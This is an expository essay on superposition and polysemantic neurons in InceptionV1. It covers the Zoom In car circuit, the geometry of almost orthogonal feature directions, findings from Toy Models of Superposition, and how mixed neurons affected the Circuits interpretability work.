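Olah and colleagues believed that superposition lets the network use fewer neurons for some features and keep the rest for more important tasks. They didn't say which tasks, but the network has to distinguish many breeds of dog and only a few kinds of car, so it might well be short of neurons for dogs.

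They attached a condition, which is that cars and dogs don't occur together. A small example shows why. Suppose three neurons each detect one dog feature, with strengths $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$, and the car signal $C$ feeds equally into all of them:

$$n_1 = D_1 + C, \qquad n_2 = D_2 + C, \qquad n_3 = D_3 + C$$

Three activations are not enough in general for a later layer to work out the strengths of four features, but they are enough if only one of the features is ever present at a time. If one neuron fires and the others are silent, a dog feature is present. If all three fire equally, a car is present. A later neuron that adds the three activations and subtracts 2 gives 1 for a car of strength 1 and nothing for a single dog feature of strength 1, so a later layer can again have a car neuron.

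If there is a dog in the car, so that $C = 1$ and $D_1 = 1$, the activations are 2, 1 and 1. Three dog features with strengths 2, 1 and 1 and no car would give the same activations. This interference is worth accepting only if such cases are rare enough that the errors hurt the network less than dedicating a neuron to cars would.

In a convolutional layer, dogs and cars interfere with each other mainly when they occur together at one position of the grid. A dog on the pavement at one end of a photograph and a car at the other interfere less than a dog leaning out of a car window. They can still interfere, because a neuron this deep in the network takes input from a large part of the image. Olah and colleagues gave no figures for how often dogs and cars overlap in ImageNet.

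*Zoom In* says that, as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur, the network can accurately retrieve the *dog* feature in a later layer. It doesn't say whether the network can also retrieve the car feature, which matters at least as much because that is the feature that lost its neuron. InceptionV1 must retrieve it somehow, because it later tells cabs from minivans. The essay leaves open whether it reads the car signal from the dog neurons or uses another route, such as the car-selective neurons that Rajaram and colleagues later found in mixed4d.

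### Spreading and packing

*Zoom In* explains superposition twice in passing but doesn't include it in its glossary. Olah and colleagues first use the word for a circuit that spreads a feature across many neurons, "presumably" to pack more features into a limited number of neurons. When they discuss the car circuit, they use it for a network that has a pure neuron and mixes it up with other features.

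These descriptions combine two distinct claims. The first, spreading, is that a feature uses several neurons that also serve other features. The second, packing, is that the layer holds more features than it has neurons. Packing forces features to share neurons, but features can also share neurons without packing.

Take one car feature $C$ and one dog feature $D$, both between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

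$$n_1 = C + D, \qquad n_2 = C - D + 1$$

Both features are spread over both neurons, and $n_1$ fires for cars and for dogs, much like 4e:55 with cats and cars. A later layer can recover both features exactly, even when an image shows both a dog and a car, because $C = (n_1 + n_2 - 1)/2$ and $D = (n_1 - n_2 + 1)/2$. But the layer uses two neurons for two features, so it saves no neurons. A network could end up like this because training didn't favor giving each feature its own neuron.

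The car circuit is evidence for spreading. Its weights run from one car neuron to several neurons that appear to detect dogs, and "Zoom In" reports this as a direct observation. The paper offers packing as an explanation, hedged with "presumably" in one place and "we believe" in the other. Observing packing would require showing that mixed4d holds more than 528 features, and the circuit shows only one car feature and some dog features. A footnote adds that a space with many dimensions has room for vastly more almost perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones, which makes packing possible in principle.

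Later writers used the terms more carefully. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as something researchers observe and superposition as a separate concept. In those terms, the essay moved from an observation to an explanation within a few sentences and used one word for both.

### Testing the circuit

Olah and colleagues argued in the essay that claims about circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. This is a good standard for judging the car circuit. They published the circuit's weights and feature visualizations, but did not report any edits, any measurement of how well the car signal survives in mixed4d, or any count of the layer's features.

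Measuring the car signal would be cheap. A researcher could record all 528 activations in mixed4d for many photographs and fit a weighted sum of them to the activation of 4c:447:

$$\hat{c} = v_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{528} v_k\, d_k$$

We can test this by measuring how well $\hat{c}$ matches $c$ on new photographs. If the car feature is in superposition, the best single neuron should match $c$ poorly, while a weighted sum of neurons should match it well, even if the sum includes only the dog neurons. The errors should also be larger on photographs that show both dogs and cars. A good fit would not prove that the network uses the car feature, because a weighted sum can pick up information that the later layers never use.

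To resolve that doubt, a researcher could set the weights from 4c:447 to the dog neurons to zero and leave everything else unchanged. If the network sends its car signal through those weights, it should get worse at recognizing cabs and minivans, while its performance on dogs should hardly change.

Rajaram and colleagues did something similar for the larger car circuit that their method found. They replaced the activations along its paths with activations from a photograph of a banana, then measured how much the network's output probabilities changed on photographs of sports cars. The effect was larger than when they chose neurons at random, by weight size, or by influence on the output. So InceptionV1 relies on these car neurons to recognize cars. But the experiment didn't isolate the dog neurons, so it can't show that the car signal passes through them.

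In another experiment, they retrained InceptionV1 to recognize pairs of objects, such as a tabby cat with a pair of pyjamas, and then disabled the neurons for one object. When they chose those neurons by the size of their weights, as they understood the 2020 essay to have done, disabling them made a negligible difference, as did disabling random neurons. The result doesn't transfer directly to 4c:447, because they used a retrained network and tested its last three layers. But a strong weight from a car neuron to a dog neuron shows only that the first *can* excite the second, not how much the network depends on the connection.

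Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, questioned the first half of the circuit, the step from windows, wheels and car bodies to cars. They asked what justifies leaving every other connection into the car neuron out of the diagram, and how much of the neuron's behaviour remains in the simplified version. In their own method, they delete most of the connections that lead to a neuron and check whether its activations on 2,000 photographs still follow the original ones. For one neuron in AlexNet, they could cut 12,864 connections down to 13. The remaining circuit responded mostly to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the neuron's optimised image had suggested something far more complicated. Evidently, an optimised image can be a poor guide to a neuron's main calculation, and Olah and colleagues' case for the car neuron depends partly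 on such images.

In the same paper, Hamblin and colleagues also tested the idea behind the "deliberate" argument, that a network can compute two things separately before it mixes them. They picked a neuron in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They looked for the smallest set of connections that preserves its response to terriers, and did the same for cylinders. Each set could be cut down until it lost the response to the other category while still preserving its own. The two sets used much the same calculations in the first layer but different ones after that. As a control, they randomly divided the terriers and cylinders into two mixed groups and repeated the procedure, and the two resulting sets of connections were nearly identical.

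This is fairly strong evidence that one neuron can combine two separate calculations. But it comes from a different network, and from a version trained with extra pressure to use few connections, which may have made the calculations easier to separate. Running the same test on 4d:417 would show whether its responses to dogs and cars are separate in the way the essay assumes.

None of these tests addresses the claim about packing, which requires a count of features. The usual tool for finding features that don't line up with neurons is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a larger learned set. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained one on each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 times as many learned directions as the layer has neurons. For mixed4d that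 makes 8,448, but the researcher chooses this number before training, so it doesn't show that the layer has 8,448 features. Some of the directions may never activate, and the others would have to be checked to see whether they correspond to something real in the images and whether later layers use them. Bozoukov was studying how the parallel branches of each layer specialize, and he gave examples of features without attempting a full list.

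Varying the network's width would also test the purpose that the authors proposed. If InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs because neurons are scarce, pure car neurons should appear more often in a version with a much wider mixed4d. Finding the same mixtures at every width would suggest that scarcity isn't the cause.

### Superposition as a motif

After describing the three circuits, Olah and colleagues turned to circuit motifs, a term from systems biology for patterns that recur across complex networks, such as those that regulate genes. Cammarata had introduced the comparison to systems biology. The researchers named three motifs, equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition, and illustrated each with one of their circuits.

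The curve detectors show equivariance, in which rotating a detector's orientation also rotates the arrangement of its weights. The pattern in the dog head circuit is unioning over cases.

Unioning and superposition have the same logical form, as the comparison of the dog head detector with 4e:55 showed. They differ in whether the network still has to tell the combined signals apart later. To recognize superposition, a researcher therefore has to look past the neuron itself to what the following layers recover, which the essay doesn't cover for the car circuit.

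A motif is a recurring pattern in circuits. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had seen the motifs they described over and over in InceptionV1 and other models, but their only example of superposition was the car detector. They also thought studying motifs might matter more in the long run than studying individual circuits. The group later published a separate article on equivariance, another motif, in the Circuits thread, but none on superposition.

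## How can a layer represent more features than it has neurons?

*Zoom In* argues that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons only in a footnote about almost perpendicular directions. The footnote states that there are exponentially many such directions, but gives no derivation or numbers. Both are fairly easy to supply, and a layer the size of mixed4d has fewer almost perpendicular directions than "exponentially many" suggests.

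### What overlap does to a reading

Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles. To see why this matters, suppose a layer stores a car feature of strength $x$ along a direction $v$ and a dog feature of strength $y$ along a direction $w$, both of length 1. The activation vector is $xv + yw$. A later neuron that reads the car feature by projecting onto $v$ gets

$$\langle xv + yw,\ v\rangle = x + y\,\langle v, w\rangle$$

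The last factor, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, is the interference per unit of the other feature. If the directions are orthogonal, the cosine is 0 and the reading is exact. If the cosine is 0.1, a dog at full strength adds 0.1 to the reading for cars.

Each orthogonal direction uses up a dimension, so a plane has room for two and mixed4d for 528. Any further direction has to overlap with some of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81, so the features interfere a lot. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many more directions that overlap only slightly.

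### Counting almost orthogonal directions

We can compare a fixed direction in $d$ dimensions with one picked at random. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can make the fixed direction the first axis. The cosine of the angle is then the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of that direction's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, the scaling that *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives for the random feature directions in its artificial test data. With 528 dimensions, this is 0.044, or an angle of about 87.5 degrees.

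Some pairs overlap more by chance, but large overlaps are very unlikely. A standard bound says that the cosine exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ random directions has fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one pair is bad can't be larger than the sum of the chances for each pair, which mathematicians call a union bound:

$$P(\text{some pair overlaps by more than } \varepsilon)\ <\ \frac{N^2}{2}\cdot 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2} = N^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

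As long as the right-hand side is no more than 1, some set of $N$ directions without a bad pair must exist. This holds for every $N$ up to

$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the footnote says. But $\varepsilon$ appears in the exponent too, and squared, so the result depends heavily on how much overlap counts as "almost orthogonal". For mixed4d, the formula yields the following:

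| Largest overlap allowed | Smallest angle | Directions the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 3 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 196 |
| 0.3 | 73° | about 140,000 |
| 0.4 | 66° | about 1.5 billion |

With an allowed overlap of 0.3, mixed4d has room for about 270 times as many directions as neurons. At 0.1, the bound guarantees fewer directions than the 528 orthogonal ones the neurons already provide. It exceeds 528 only when the allowed overlap is above about 0.22.

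More than 528 directions with overlaps below 0.1 are still possible, because the bound describes what random choice achieves and careful choice can do better. For example, there is a 528 by 528 table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all orthogonal (a Hadamard matrix). Its rows, scaled to length 1, together with the 528 single neurons make 1,056 directions, and no two of them overlap by more than 0.044. So mixed4d has room for twice as many features as neurons with little overlap, but the footnote's geometry doesn't guarantee that a layer this size can fit a hundred times as many with overlaps that small.

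The footnote doesn't account for the fact that a ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, while about half the entries of a random direction are negative. If you make all the entries positive, two random directions have a cosine of about 0.64, which is far from orthogonal. A layer can get around this in at least two ways. It can give some neurons a positive resting level, so that a feature can lower their activation as well as raise it. Or each feature can use only a few neurons. If every feature switches on 20 of the 528 neurons, chosen at random, two features share less than one neuron on average and have an average cosine of 0.04. *Zoom In*'s drawing of the car feature, spread over a handful of neurons in mixed4d, is closer to this second arrangement.

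### Six features in four neurons

In a hypothetical layer of four neurons, each feature switches on two neurons. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4}. Each neuron responds to three features, and a researcher who looked at a neuron's dataset examples would call it polysemantic if its three features were unrelated.

The next layer has one reader neuron per feature. Its weights are 1 on the two neurons of its pair and 0 on the others, and its bias is −1:

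$$r_{ij} = \max(0,\ n_i + n_j - 1)$$

Suppose only feature {1,3} is present, at strength 1, so neurons 1 and 3 are at 1 and the others at 0. Its reader computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The reader for {1,2} shares one neuron with it and computes $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. The reader for {2,4} shares none and computes $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, which the ReLU turns into 0. Each of the other five features also activates only its own reader when it is present alone, so the next layer has six pure neurons again, although the layer in between has only four.

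Two pairs that share a neuron have a cosine of 0.5, so these features aren't almost orthogonal, and a plain projection would have a great deal of interference. The bias and the ReLU remove this interference by cutting off any evidence that comes from only one neuron of the pair. They also remove weak features. A feature at strength 0.5 gives $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, so the code suits features that are either clearly present or clearly absent.

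This scheme breaks down when two features occur together. If {1,3} and {2,4} are both present, all four neurons are at 1 and all six readers fire, four of them for features that are absent. A better reader couldn't fix this, because {1,2} with {3,4}, and {1,4} with {2,3}, produce the same four activations.

Features that share a neuron cause a milder problem. When {1,2} and {1,3} are both present, neurons 1 to 4 have activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The readers for those two features give 2 instead of 1, and the readers for {1,4} and {2,3} give 1 instead of 0. But no other two features produce these activations, so a more complex calculation could still identify the two that were present.

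If {1,3} represents cars and {2,4} represents dogs, this collision never happens as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur, which is the condition given in *Zoom In*. But *Zoom In* states that condition for only one pair of features. A layer that packs features everywhere needs something like it for every pair, and six features already make fifteen pairs.

### How rare features have to be

Olah and colleagues didn't say how rarely cars and dogs must appear together for superposition to be worthwhile, or how much harm a collision does. We can make a rough estimate for the invented example. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and count each reader with a wrong output as one error. If the layer gave four features a neuron each and ignored the other two, it would make about $2p$ errors per input, one whenever an ignored feature is present. If it packed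 in all six, it would make no errors when at most one feature is present. When any two are present, four readers are wrong. There are fifteen possible pairs, each with probability of about $p^2$, so the layer would make about $60p^2$ errors per input.

Packing and leaving two features out make equally many errors at $p = 1/30$. If each feature is present one time in a hundred, packing makes less than a third as many errors as leaving two out. If each is present one time in ten, it makes more than twice as many. The exact threshold doesn't apply to InceptionV1, but the reason a threshold exists does. Ignoring a feature causes errors every time the feature appears, while sharing neurons causes errors only when features collide, and collisions become rare much faster than the features do. ImageNet might be an awkward case because it includes many breeds of dog, so a feature for one breed's ears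 is rare in the training photographs but a feature for dogs in general isn't.

Two and a half years after the essay, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used small trained networks to test whether superposition depends on features being rare. Olah, by then at Anthropic, was a coauthor. They generated artificial features that were each zero with a set probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1, and some counted more than others toward the network's score. The network had to compress the features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstruct them using a final ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged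 as a pentagon. The same network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. In a version with ten features and a ReLU layer of five neurons, the best networks gave each neuron a single feature as long as features were present at least half the time. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so training produced the same kind of code as the invented example.

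Elhage and colleagues wrote that polysemantic neurons in the vision work had led to the superposition hypothesis, one of the most plausible explanations for them. As far as they knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network before. They also reported that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. This is consistent with their toy networks, which shared neurons more when features were rarer, because later layers detect rarer things, such as a floppy ear rather than an edge. But they gave no counts for InceptionV1, and other things change with depth too. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, so there is little doubt about the toy networks. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, where the features and their rarity aren't known in advance.

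### What interference costs

*Toy Models of Superposition* also supplies the accounting that the 2020 essay lacked. Let $W_i$ be the list of weights with which feature $i$ drives the neurons of the small layer, $b_i$ the bias of its reader, and $I_i$ its importance. For inputs with a single feature present at strength 1, the network's error is

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

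The sum on the left is the error from representing features badly or not at all. The sum on the right is interference, the false signal that feature $i$ causes in the readout for feature $j$. Without the ReLU and the biases, the error from overlap outweighs any gain from an extra feature, which is why purely linear networks don't use superposition. With them, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU sets it to zero, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one. In the six-feature example, $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ is 2, the overlaps are 1 or 0, and the bias is −1, so both sums are zero. Training minimises this error plus the error from inputs with several features, which counts for less as features get rarer.

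How a network arranges features depends on which ones occur together as well as how often each occurs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never appear together and found that the networks tended to place them in opposite directions in the same dimension. Features that always appear together got orthogonal directions if there was room. If InceptionV1 behaves the same way, its mixed neurons should combine things that seldom appear in the same photograph, perhaps cats and cars or dogs and cars, but not dogs and leads. Someone could check this by counting which objects appear together in ImageNet and comparing the counts with the facets of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons.

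Interference also affects the weights that researchers study to find circuits. When features share neurons, some connections between features in neighbouring layers exist only because feature directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to understanding a whole network's circuits, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one example. The 2020 method of tracing circuits through their largest weights does not account for them.

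### Why "exponentially many" is too generous

Mixed4d could have directions for about 140,000 features if overlaps of up to 0.3 are allowed. Interference limits how many of those features can be active at once, because it adds up across active features, although positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If $k$ other features are active at full strength in random directions, the error in reading one feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons. With 528 neurons and 50 other active features, the error is about 0.31, which might be tolerable against a signal of 1.

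If each of the 140,000 features is present 1% of the time, about 1,400 are active at any moment, and the typical error is 1.6, which is larger than the signal. Adding features increases the number active at once unless each feature also becomes rarer. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features only if the number active at once stays small as the total grows.

Elhage and colleagues made the same point with results from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. If each feature has a fixed probability of being present, the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its number of neurons. That proportion is larger when features are rarer. In their bound, going from features present one time in a hundred to one time in a thousand raises the limit nearly sevenfold. The bound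 is only an upper limit on superposition and doesn't show that training gets near it.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features along directions from being able to read each one with a simple projection. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at a time and any calculation may be used to recover them, about $k\log(m/k)$ neurons are enough. If each feature has to be readable by projection, about $k^2\log m$ neurons are enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that the number can't be much smaller. Twice as many simultaneous features therefore need about four times as many neurons. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the projection doesn't help much at scale, although it was enough in the small example above. This matters for *Zoom In* because a neuron in the next layer of InceptionV1 reads features in just this way. Similarly, in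 the four-neuron example, an elaborate calculation could separate the two overlapping features but the simple readers could not.

Garg and colleagues also correct the footnote. A feature's direction needs to be almost orthogonal to the directions used to read other features, but not to the directions along which those features are stored, because a feature can be stored along one direction and read along another. The count of almost orthogonal vectors therefore describes one good way to pack features, and a network might use others. The senses of a word don't have to be perpendicular in an earlier use of the geometry either, where several senses share one word embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word). *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of more features than dimensions to that work on embeddings.

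### Storing features and computing with them

In the car circuit, a dedicated neuron in mixed4c detects cars, and neurons in mixed4d then carry that information. The footnote is also about carrying information, and it leaves open whether a layer could use shared neurons to compute more features than it has neurons, which is harder. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) says that a layer computes in superposition if it produces more features than it has neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that interference is simple to describe for storage, where it is the overlap between directions, but is less well understood for computation.

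Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can do some computation on more features than they have neurons. They trained a layer of 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. If each neuron served only one feature, each absolute value would take two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. The neurons did serve one feature each when features were present at least 30% of the time. As features became rarer, more neurons served several, and when features were present one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. These neurons resemble the dog neurons in the car circuit.

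The limits are much stricter for computing features than for storing them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a layer that checks whether each pair of its input features is present together, with a small error, using fewer neurons than it has inputs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Ten times as many neurons would therefore raise this limit by somewhat less than a hundred times, while the number of directions available for storing features grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The footnote's geometry applies only to storage. If mixed4d is short of neurons for dogs, storing the car signal among the dog neurons frees some of them, but the layer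 still has to compute every new dog feature, which is subject to the stricter limit.

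## How did polysemantic neurons affect the rest of the Circuits work?

Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, made it harder for the Circuits researchers to understand a whole network piece by piece. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), a set of slides for the computer vision conference CVPR 2020, divides the job into two steps, first understanding every neuron correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because a weight is just a number until you know what the neurons at both ends respond to. Polysemantic neurons make the first step harder and the second much harder.

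### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge. They explained that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Mixed4d has 528 neurons and mixed4e has 832, which makes 439,296 pairs of neurons. If every neuron had five meanings, there would be about 11 million pairs of meanings.

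*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Two such neurons would have about 13 connections between their patterns, although some of the patterns may be related.

The larger problem is that the connections can't be read one at a time. Suppose neuron $n_1$ fires for cats and cars, neuron $n_2$ fires only for cats, and a later neuron $q$ detects cars by subtracting one from the other:

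$$n_1 = \mathrm{cat} + \mathrm{car}, \qquad n_2 = \mathrm{cat}, \qquad q = n_1 - n_2 = \mathrm{car}$$

A researcher who looks only at the weight from $n_1$ to $q$ would conclude that cats excite $q$, while the weight from $n_2$ suggests that cats inhibit it. Cats actually have no effect on $q$, but the only way to find this out is to add up the contributions of every neuron that responds to cats, even weakly.

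A researcher who knew the features could do this easily. A cat activates the two neurons in the pattern (1, 1) and a car activates them in the pattern (1, 0). Multiplying each pattern by the weights (1, −1) correctly gives 0 for cats and 1 for cars. So circuits with polysemantic neurons can be read in principle, but someone has to find the features first, and looking at neurons one by one may not be enough.

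Polysemantic neurons also complicate the experiments that test a circuit. Olah's slides describe removing the InceptionV1 neuron for right-facing heads with necks, after which the network misclassified animals facing right, as expected from what that neuron detects. Removing 4e:55 should affect cats, cars and anything else the neuron responds to, so a researcher who knew about only one of these would make the wrong prediction.

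### Unfolding, training and disentangling

Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually resolve polysemantic neurons, and they suggested two ways to do it. One was to "unfold" a network so that its polysemantic neurons become pure features. For 4e:55, this would presumably mean separate units for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, each with its own weights. The essay doesn't explain how to unfold a network.

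Unfolding mixed4d, which has 528 neurons, would take more than 528 units if the layer holds more than 528 features. If it holds no more features than neurons and only spreads them over shared neurons, 528 units in different directions would be enough. A working method of unfolding would therefore have been a test of superposition as well as a remedy for it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project and applies sparse autoencoders, which come close to what the essay meant by unfolding.

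The other suggestion was to train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons. This would help only with new networks. If networks mix features to save neurons, a network that can't mix them has to be larger or do without some features, but if the mixing is an accident of training, preventing it should have little effect on either. Olah and colleagues did not estimate how large these effects would be.

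Olah and colleagues also wrote that research on disentangled representations studies essentially the same problem. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates corresponds to one property of the input. In a network that generates faces, for example, one coordinate might control the lighting and another the direction of the head. But they noted that this research tended to focus on known features inside generative models. If you know that lighting is one of the features, you can vary the lighting and see which coordinates change. Nobody had a list of InceptionV1's features to start from, and the group hadn't expected some of the features it found, such as the detectors for a change from fine to coarse detail.

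### The neurons without a label

A month after the essay, the group published its catalogue of early vision, the first five layers of InceptionV1. The catalogue sorts the 1,056 neurons in these layers into families such as line, curve and fur detectors. The researchers suspected that some families were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or said they had little confidence in them. They had studied a few neurons for months and many others for only a few minutes.

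In his slides, Olah put the coverage of early vision at about 80%, which leaves roughly 210 neurons unexplained. He said the group understood about 3,000 of the whole network's 10,000 neurons quite well, but Szegedy and colleagues' table gives a total of 5,808. With that total and 80% coverage of the early layers, the group would have understood a little under half of the neurons in the later layers. This would fit the later observation that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. But the group had started with the early layers because they are easier to study, so the figures would probably have looked much the same without any polysemantic neurons.

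An unexplained neuron isn't necessarily polysemantic. The catalogue includes many neurons in mixed3b that have no simple low-level description but aren't specific to any object either. Some seem to be partway to detecting certain animal body parts but still respond to many other things. A neuron like that may mix unrelated features, or it may track a single property that people have no word for. Conversely, a neuron that got a sensible label after a few minutes of attention may have a second facet that nobody noticed. The 20% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of polysemantic neurons in early vision.

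### How pure were the curve detectors?

The most careful work on secondary responses concerns the curve detectors in mixed3b. One of the four main claims in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is that these neurons are pure, meaning that they are not polysemantic and have no meaningful secondary function. The paper uses "polysemantic" for neurons that prefer different kinds of images about equally, which is narrower than the definition in *Zoom In*. A neuron that responds strongly to curves and weakly to something unrelated would be polysemantic under the *Zoom In* definition but not under this one.

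The researchers did look for weak responses, though. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images for neuron 3b:379 by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images with no curve. The labels matched the strong activations well, but strong activations are rare, because the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly.

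To find out how much the weak activations matter, Cammarata and colleagues split up the neuron's average output over the dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_a a\,P(a)$$

where each level of activation $a$ counts in proportion to its strength and to how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups.

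Cammarata and colleagues attributed the remaining images to labelling errors and to noise that makes the neuron misfire. For each image, they multiplied the activations in mixed3a by the weights into 3b:379 and drew a picture of the result, which shows what made the neuron fire. Many images without an obvious curve turned out to contain a subtle one. Cammarata had also found subtle curves hard to judge because he had looked at so many that he was seeing afterimages. The pictures of the neuron's inputs aren't independent evidence, because the strongest inputs to 3b:379 are themselves curve detectors, which makes the pictures somewhat likely to show curves. It is fair to call the neuron a curve detector, and nobody has found a second function for it, but the interpretation of a large part of its average output depends on this explanation of the remaining images.

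The same article describes neurons with clearer secondary responses. Curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, which Cammarata and colleagues called echoes. The echoes are gone in mixed3b. The ten curve detectors there leave gaps between their preferred orientations, which are partly filled by "double curve" neurons that respond to curves in two orientations.

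It isn't obvious whether a double curve neuron is polysemantic. It responds to two different things, but both are curves. However, a later neuron that detects a particular shape may depend on which curve is present, and the double curve neuron's activation doesn't distinguish between them. As with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, that information has to come from other neurons. Cammarata and colleagues treated double curve neurons as part of the curve family and didn't discuss superposition in connection with them. Later researchers used sparse autoencoders to split some of them into separate curve features.

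Neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs that excited it showed the tops of cups and pans from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it detects a tilted circle in three dimensions, which explains all three angles, and offered it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. A researcher who had looked only at the tuning curves might have counted it as polysemantic, and any count of polysemantic neurons could include similar mistakes.

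In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) used diverse optimised images to study 15 neurons in mixed3a that detect changes in detail. All the images showed fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and the researchers were reasonably confident that a sensitivity to other patterns would have shown up. They also noticed that the neurons' input for fine detail seems to respond slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why those colours appear in the optimised images.

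Their analysis also relied on directions rather than single neurons. They split the incoming weights into two components, one for fine detail and one for coarse, each a weighted sum of many neurons in the previous layer. In a loose sense, the feature "fine detail" is spread over many neurons, but those neurons all seem to detect some kind of fine texture, unlike the car feature, which is spread over neurons that detect dogs.

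Much of this part of the thread therefore deals with neurons that the group had found to be pure. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the handwritten curve detectors with the originals on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and the two sets behaved similarly. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the network detects curves, but a test that uses only curves can't show whether the neurons also respond to other things.

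### Working around mixed neurons

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) had to deal with polysemantic neurons more directly in *Visualizing Weights*, because their methods had to work on any neuron. They described four places where these neurons cause trouble.

One of the Circuits researchers' methods combines all the weights at each position of a neuron's input patch into a single picture. If a position responds to several very different things, a single picture can't show them all.

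Voss and colleagues wrote that the narrow compression layers inside the Inception modules are often polysemantic because they compress so much information, though they gave no measurements. This is the closest the later articles come to the idea that networks mix features because they have too few neurons. The car neuron 4c:447 comes after one of these layers, which reduces 512 channels to 24 before the 5×5 filter, according to Szegedy and colleagues' table.

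To get around these layers, the researchers used their usual method of multiplying the weights on either side. If the mixtures in the 24 channels cancel out in the next step, they also cancel out in the product, for the same reason as in the cat and car sum above. The method can mislead when the ReLU in between matters. For example, boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to coarse detail in either direction. The two cases cancel in the multiplied weights, so fine detail appears to have no effect on the detectors, when it actually excites them in one context and inhibits them in another. The method also only skips the mixed layer, so it doesn't help with a layer like mixed4d, where researchers want to understand the mixed neurons themselves.

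Voss and colleagues also admitted that they usually looked at the largest weights and ignored a long tail of small ones. They didn't know how much this left out, but thought polysemantic neurons suggested "a very important and subtle story" there. Small weights can add up when a feature is spread across many neurons. If a feature activates 100 neurons at 0.1 each, and each has a weight of 0.1 to a later neuron, the total effect is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$. A single neuron with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1 has the same effect, but a diagram of the largest weights would include only that neuron. Voss and colleagues saw some hope in networks trained to have few connections, but called it speculative to extend conclusions from them to ordinary networks.

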